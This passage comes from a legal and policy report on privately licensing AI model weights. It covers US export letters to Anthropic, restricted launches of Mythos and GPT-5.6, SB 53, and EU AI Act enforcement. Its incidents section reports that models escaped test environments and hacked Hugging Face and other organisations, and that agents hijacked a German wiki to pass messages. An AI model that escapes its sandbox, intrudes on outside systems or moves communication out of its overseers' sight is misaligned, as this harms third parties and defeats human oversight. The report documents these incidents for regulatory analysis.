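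The control did not cover published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than the largest published model, so one company's public release could have removed the control from its competitors' private weights. A closed model built on published weights was also exempt if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

The rule also applied to foreign developers. If a company abroad trained a model on certain chips or servers subject to US rules, the model's weights were subject to them too. A French developer could have needed an American licence to deliver a large enough private model to a bank in Germany.

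None of this took practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and formally did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and states that the old one "has never been enforced". According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, the new rule removes both the control on weights and its extension to foreign-made weights.

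The new rule concerns chips, but it can affect private licences of weights indirectly. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to, or for, companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Holland & Knight point out that BIS reads "for" to include a customer from elsewhere that uses the data centre and provides AI models to a Chinese company. A European developer that rents a large amount of capacity in a data centre and licenses weights to a client in Shanghai could therefore trigger the licence requirement for chips sent there, even though no list entry covers the weights.

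### The June 2026 letters

The government can also control a single company's models by letter. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to the letter's text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

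Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, and disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. On 26 June a second letter let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5, but kept Fable 5 restricted (quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News (2026). National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the government never published the order in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules.

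Lawyers doubted the order mainly because Anthropic's customers had only hosted access. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) calls Commerce's position novel. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a user who sends a prompt never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Commerce could argue that customers can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but the order's withdrawal a week later may have left the court with little to decide.

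A private licence removes the objection that nothing has left the country. The customer abroad receives the whole file, which is an export on any reading, so Commerce could block the delivery on much firmer ground. A developer could still object to the legal basis, because the order relied partly on a section about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, and Germany is not an obvious target for that section.

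| Transaction | Ordinary US export rules | Under a letter like that of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights with no limits on sharing | Outside the rules once published | Probably out of reach once published |
| Delivering a copy to the bank in Frankfurt | An export, normally without a licence | Licence needed |
| Letting a German employee in New York open the weights | Probably a deemed export, normally without a licence | Licence needed |
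| The bank sending its copy on to a branch in Singapore | A re-export, normally without a licence | Licence needed |
| Answering the bank's prompts from American servers | Not an export, on BIS's earlier advice | Licence needed, but on a disputed reading |

If such a letter arrived after the bank had received the weights, the developer couldn't switch off the copy in Frankfurt, and the bank's continued use of it there wouldn't obviously be a new export. The bank would lose updates, and it would need permission to send the weights to another country or perhaps to give staff of other nationalities access to them. But its system would keep running while hosted customers lost theirs. French president Emmanuel Macron warned that month about a country that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", and a foreign bank might reasonably pay extra for a copy just to avoid that risk.

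The developer has the opposite concern, because a letter that arrived between signing and delivery would leave it with a contract it couldn't lawfully perform. The licence should make delivery conditional on export permission and specify who bears the loss. It should also bind the bank to US re-export rules, which apply to the file wherever it goes.

A letter that arrived before a public release would be harder to analyse, since uploading an unpublished file for the world to download also sends it abroad. Such a letter would raise a free speech question that American courts haven't answered for weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a student, challenged rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The news outlet SAN (2026) reports that an appeal panel found the restrictions unconstitutional in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never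 finished the rehearing. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, sees no reason to protect the distribution of weights automatically, because weights are less like writing than source code is. A developer delivering a file to one bank under a confidentiality clause would have an even weaker claim to be speaking to the public.

Commerce could replace letters with a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing holding category, 0Y521, to set technical limits for the models it is concerned about. Unless BIS also changed its definition of "published", such a rule would restrict a copy privately licensed to a customer in Frankfurt but not an equally capable open-weight model.

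## What has happened when models went only to selected customers?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave only selected customers access to a new model. Both published a system card, the long safety document that accompanies a new model, as soon as those customers got access. These launches are the closest thing so far to a practical test of private licensing, but the comparison is loose because the customers got hosted access and apparently none received the weights.

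### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and outsiders got access on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, an ability that would help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic therefore offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

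Participants sent prompts and received answers through Anthropic's API or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic set aside $100 million in usage credits. If anyone outside Anthropic held the weights, it was probably the cloud companies, since AWS, for example, runs the models on Bedrock itself.

Anthropic was inconsistent about whether giving the model to selected partners counted as release. It wrote in the system card that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners", but stated in a footnote that "the model has not been released". It used "deploying" for making the model available to its own staff. California's SB 53, by contrast, counts giving access to a single partner as deployment, but not internal use.

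SB 53 had been in force for three months by then, so Anthropic had to publish a transparency report when the first partner got access. It published the system card the same day. Anthropic didn't present the card as a legal duty, and wrote that it considered it important to document the model "despite the lack of general access". But the card covers tests under the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for SB 53. It also includes much of what a transparency report must contain, such as the type of output, the permitted uses and a way to contact the company.

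The safeguards were looser than for a public model. Anthropic ran detectors for cyber misuse but didn't block the requests they flagged, so that trusted defenders could work freely. It kept real-time filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could accept the looser cyber safeguards because it had vetted the partners and could still monitor what they did. A bank with its own copy of the weights could have the same freedom without Anthropic monitoring its use.

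Anthropic later widened access but kept it restricted. According to notices on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and limited Mythos 5.1, a later version, to "a small set of vetted organizations".

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, to around 20 companies on 26 June 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day and made the models generally available on 9 July, nearly two weeks later.

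The companies appear to have had hosted access too. OpenAI described protections against sensitive cyber requests and repeated misuse, and these work best when the developer can see the requests.

OpenAI called the step a "limited preview" and promised to continue testing with its partners before "releasing more broadly". It could perhaps have argued that the partners had access mainly to evaluate the models, which SB 53 doesn't count as deployment, but it didn't need to because the system card was already public. Both launches are therefore consistent with the reading that supplying a few chosen customers is enough to require a report. However, neither company has conceded this, and both had published system cards for earlier models anyway.

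Accounts differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI wrote that it limited the preview at the US government's request and had shared the participants' names with the government. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the government approved each name and that the Commerce Department approved the wider release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted."

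According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to the order that had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. That may be legally correct. But Commerce had used export controls against Anthropic two weeks earlier, so OpenAI would have had good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

### The June executive order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates after classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. The definition does not depend on training compute.

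Under the framework, a developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release a covered model "to other trusted partners". This timing depends on the planned release to selected partners, which may come long before any public launch. The government could also help choose those partners.

The order uses "release" more broadly than its everyday sense, to include supply to a small group. It doesn't distinguish hosted access from a copy of the weights, so a private licence could count as release. But the Frankfurt bank probably wouldn't count as a "trusted partner". The order doesn't define that term, but it links early access to the security of critical infrastructure, and a German bank's search of its own documents isn't closely related to that.

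A developer can also decline. Under Section 3, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. But the order left other powers intact, and Commerce used export law to restrict Anthropic's models ten days later.

The agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework. GPT-5.6 was generally available by then, so OpenAI probably negotiated its arrangement directly with officials.

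| Measure | Event that triggers it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report under SB 53 | A third party gets a new frontier model | Yes |
| Early government access under the June order | The developer plans to release a covered model to trusted partners | No |
| Government review of GPT-5.6 customers | OpenAI briefed officials on its planned launch, and they asked for a limited preview | No, according to OpenAI and the White House |
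| The June export letter to Anthropic | Export of the named models, or access by foreign persons | Yes, until Commerce withdrew it |

### The European Commission before and after 2 August

When Mythos Preview appeared, the Commission couldn't yet demand access to a model or fine its developer. It also wasn't certain that the AI Act applied. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS says it is unclear whether the Act would cover a model blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there. CMS adds that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on the market.

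The second point seems optimistic. Anthropic had set a price for the model, and partners were using it to find flaws in real software. Under the Commission's guidelines, opening an interface to a first customer in the Union places the model on the market, even if few customers have access. Anthropic would have had a much better case if no partner used the model in the Union.

In April, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the EU Code of Practice, which Anthropic had committed to, includes an obligation to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*). He later said that once the Commission's powers began, it would secure access to Mythos if needed (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The EU eventually tested the model, but US export controls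 contributed to a months-long delay (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information, request access to a model, require safety measures, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission still calls informal technical dialogue its "first tool of choice".

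The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some were about missing training summaries, and others, according to Mondaq, were about safety and security and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The safety and security requests covered physical, human and AI-related threats to the models, independent evaluation, and monitoring after launch. Any of these topics could lead to questions about copies held by customers, although the Commission hasn't published the requests.

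The best-known inquiries concern incidents during model testing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes Claude's internet access to a misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that both developers had briefed the Commission before its powers began.

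*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report, states that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies. By 6 December, the Commission had imposed no penalty in either case.

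Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, since both happened during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", but they want new liability rules to fill the gap.

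Regnier rejects that reading. He says the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Much may depend on whether the models were already on the market, because the testing exclusion covers only the period before that. The Commission has also asked whether the intrusions affected any organisation in the EU, which may matter too.

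The Frankfurt developer can't use the exclusion for a model it has already delivered to the bank. But the dispute affects when the AI Office can start asking questions. If the lawyers are right, the Office's powers over a new model may begin only when the developer first supplies it to someone. With a private licence, that may happen when the parties sign a confidential contract.

### No known case in California

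California's attorney general doesn't appear to have brought any case under SB 53 in the eleven months since the law took effect. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, because the act gives no private right of action, according to National Law Review. A competitor that suspected an unreported licence could only complain to the attorney general. New York's law has no enforcement record yet because it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

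### How a regulator would find an unannounced licence

Regulators knew about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 because the developers announced them, and the Mistral deals are public because HSBC and BNP Paribas chose to publicise them. A developer and a bank could instead keep a deal private, and nothing in the AI Act or the state frontier laws requires an ordinary licensee to report that it holds a copy of the weights.

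| Source | Who sees it | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification that training will pass 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | The model exists and how much compute it used | The customers |
| Model Report under the EU Code | AI Office | The expected use, and perhaps the bank's name | Some later licences |
| Disclosure statement | New York's new office | The developer's owners, addresses and contacts | The models and the customers |
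| Incident report | EU or state authorities | A copy involved in a theft or in serious harm | Every copy that causes no trouble |
| Whistleblower | Whichever authority the person contacts | Potentially the whole deal | Any deal that insiders keep quiet about |

Developers normally submit the compute notification early, often while the model is still in training. A developer outside Europe with no plans to sell there may not regard itself as a provider, and might notify the Commission only when it starts negotiating with the Frankfurt bank. Once the notification arrives, the AI Office knows which developer to question, but SB 53 requires no equivalent notification.

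A Model Report is the most informative of the routine documents, but the AI Office receives one only if the developer has signed the Code and accepts that a private licence counts as placing the model on the market. A developer that wrongly believed it didn't count would send nothing. If the model already had hosted customers, the developer would send an update only if it decided that the new licence changed its risk assessment.

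Models below the systemic-risk threshold are much harder to notice. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories to the Code give the AI Office their technical documentation only when it asks. Developers must still publish a training summary, which may be the only visible sign of a model sold to one bank.

New York's disclosure statement is less useful than it sounds because it identifies who owns a large frontier developer and where to find it, but doesn't list its models or licensees. A developer that filed on time could license its weights to ten banks without changing the statement. The state would learn more from the transparency report, but that doesn't name customers either, and the developer doesn't have to repeat it for later customers.

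The risk summaries that large developers send to California cover only internal use, so they would not include the bank's copy. Export paperwork is unlikely to help either, because a delivery to Germany normally needs no licence.

Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, and the developer may be slow to learn of a problem on the bank's servers. Even an incident involving a developer's own agents can take months to reach the authorities. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages, and OpenAI later filed a report with the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission wouldn't disclose when it received the report, although the Act requires reporting without undue delay. In California, the public may never learn of individual incidents, because the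 state's annual reports, which start in 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated, according to ZwillGen.

Whistleblowers could reveal more than any of these documents. The AI Office's whistleblower tool is open to people "working with" providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That might include the bank's technicians as well as the developer's staff.

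SB 53's protection against retaliation is narrower. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that it covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. It probably doesn't protect a sales manager who negotiated the licence, or the bank's staff, who aren't the developer's employees. Covered employees can report violations of the act, such as supplying a new model without publishing a report. The developer may not adopt rules that prevent them from reporting violations, so a confidentiality clause in the licence shouldn't stop them.

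The bank could also complain to the AI Office as a company building on the model. Mondaq says a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis to open an inquiry. But a bank that agreed to keep the deal secret would probably complain only after falling out with the developer.

The simplest method is for the AI Office to ask each provider who holds copies of its weights. The Office can require any provider of a general-purpose model to supply the information needed to show that it complies with its duties. For a model with systemic risk, those duties include protecting the model against theft, so the Office could reasonably ask this. A developer that follows the Code should be able to answer, since the Code requires an internal registry of all copies. A provider that ignores the request or answers inaccurately can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules.

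The AI Office can only question developers it already knows about, and it needs staff to send the questions and check the answers. It employs around 125 people, and Benifei doubts that this is nearly enough.
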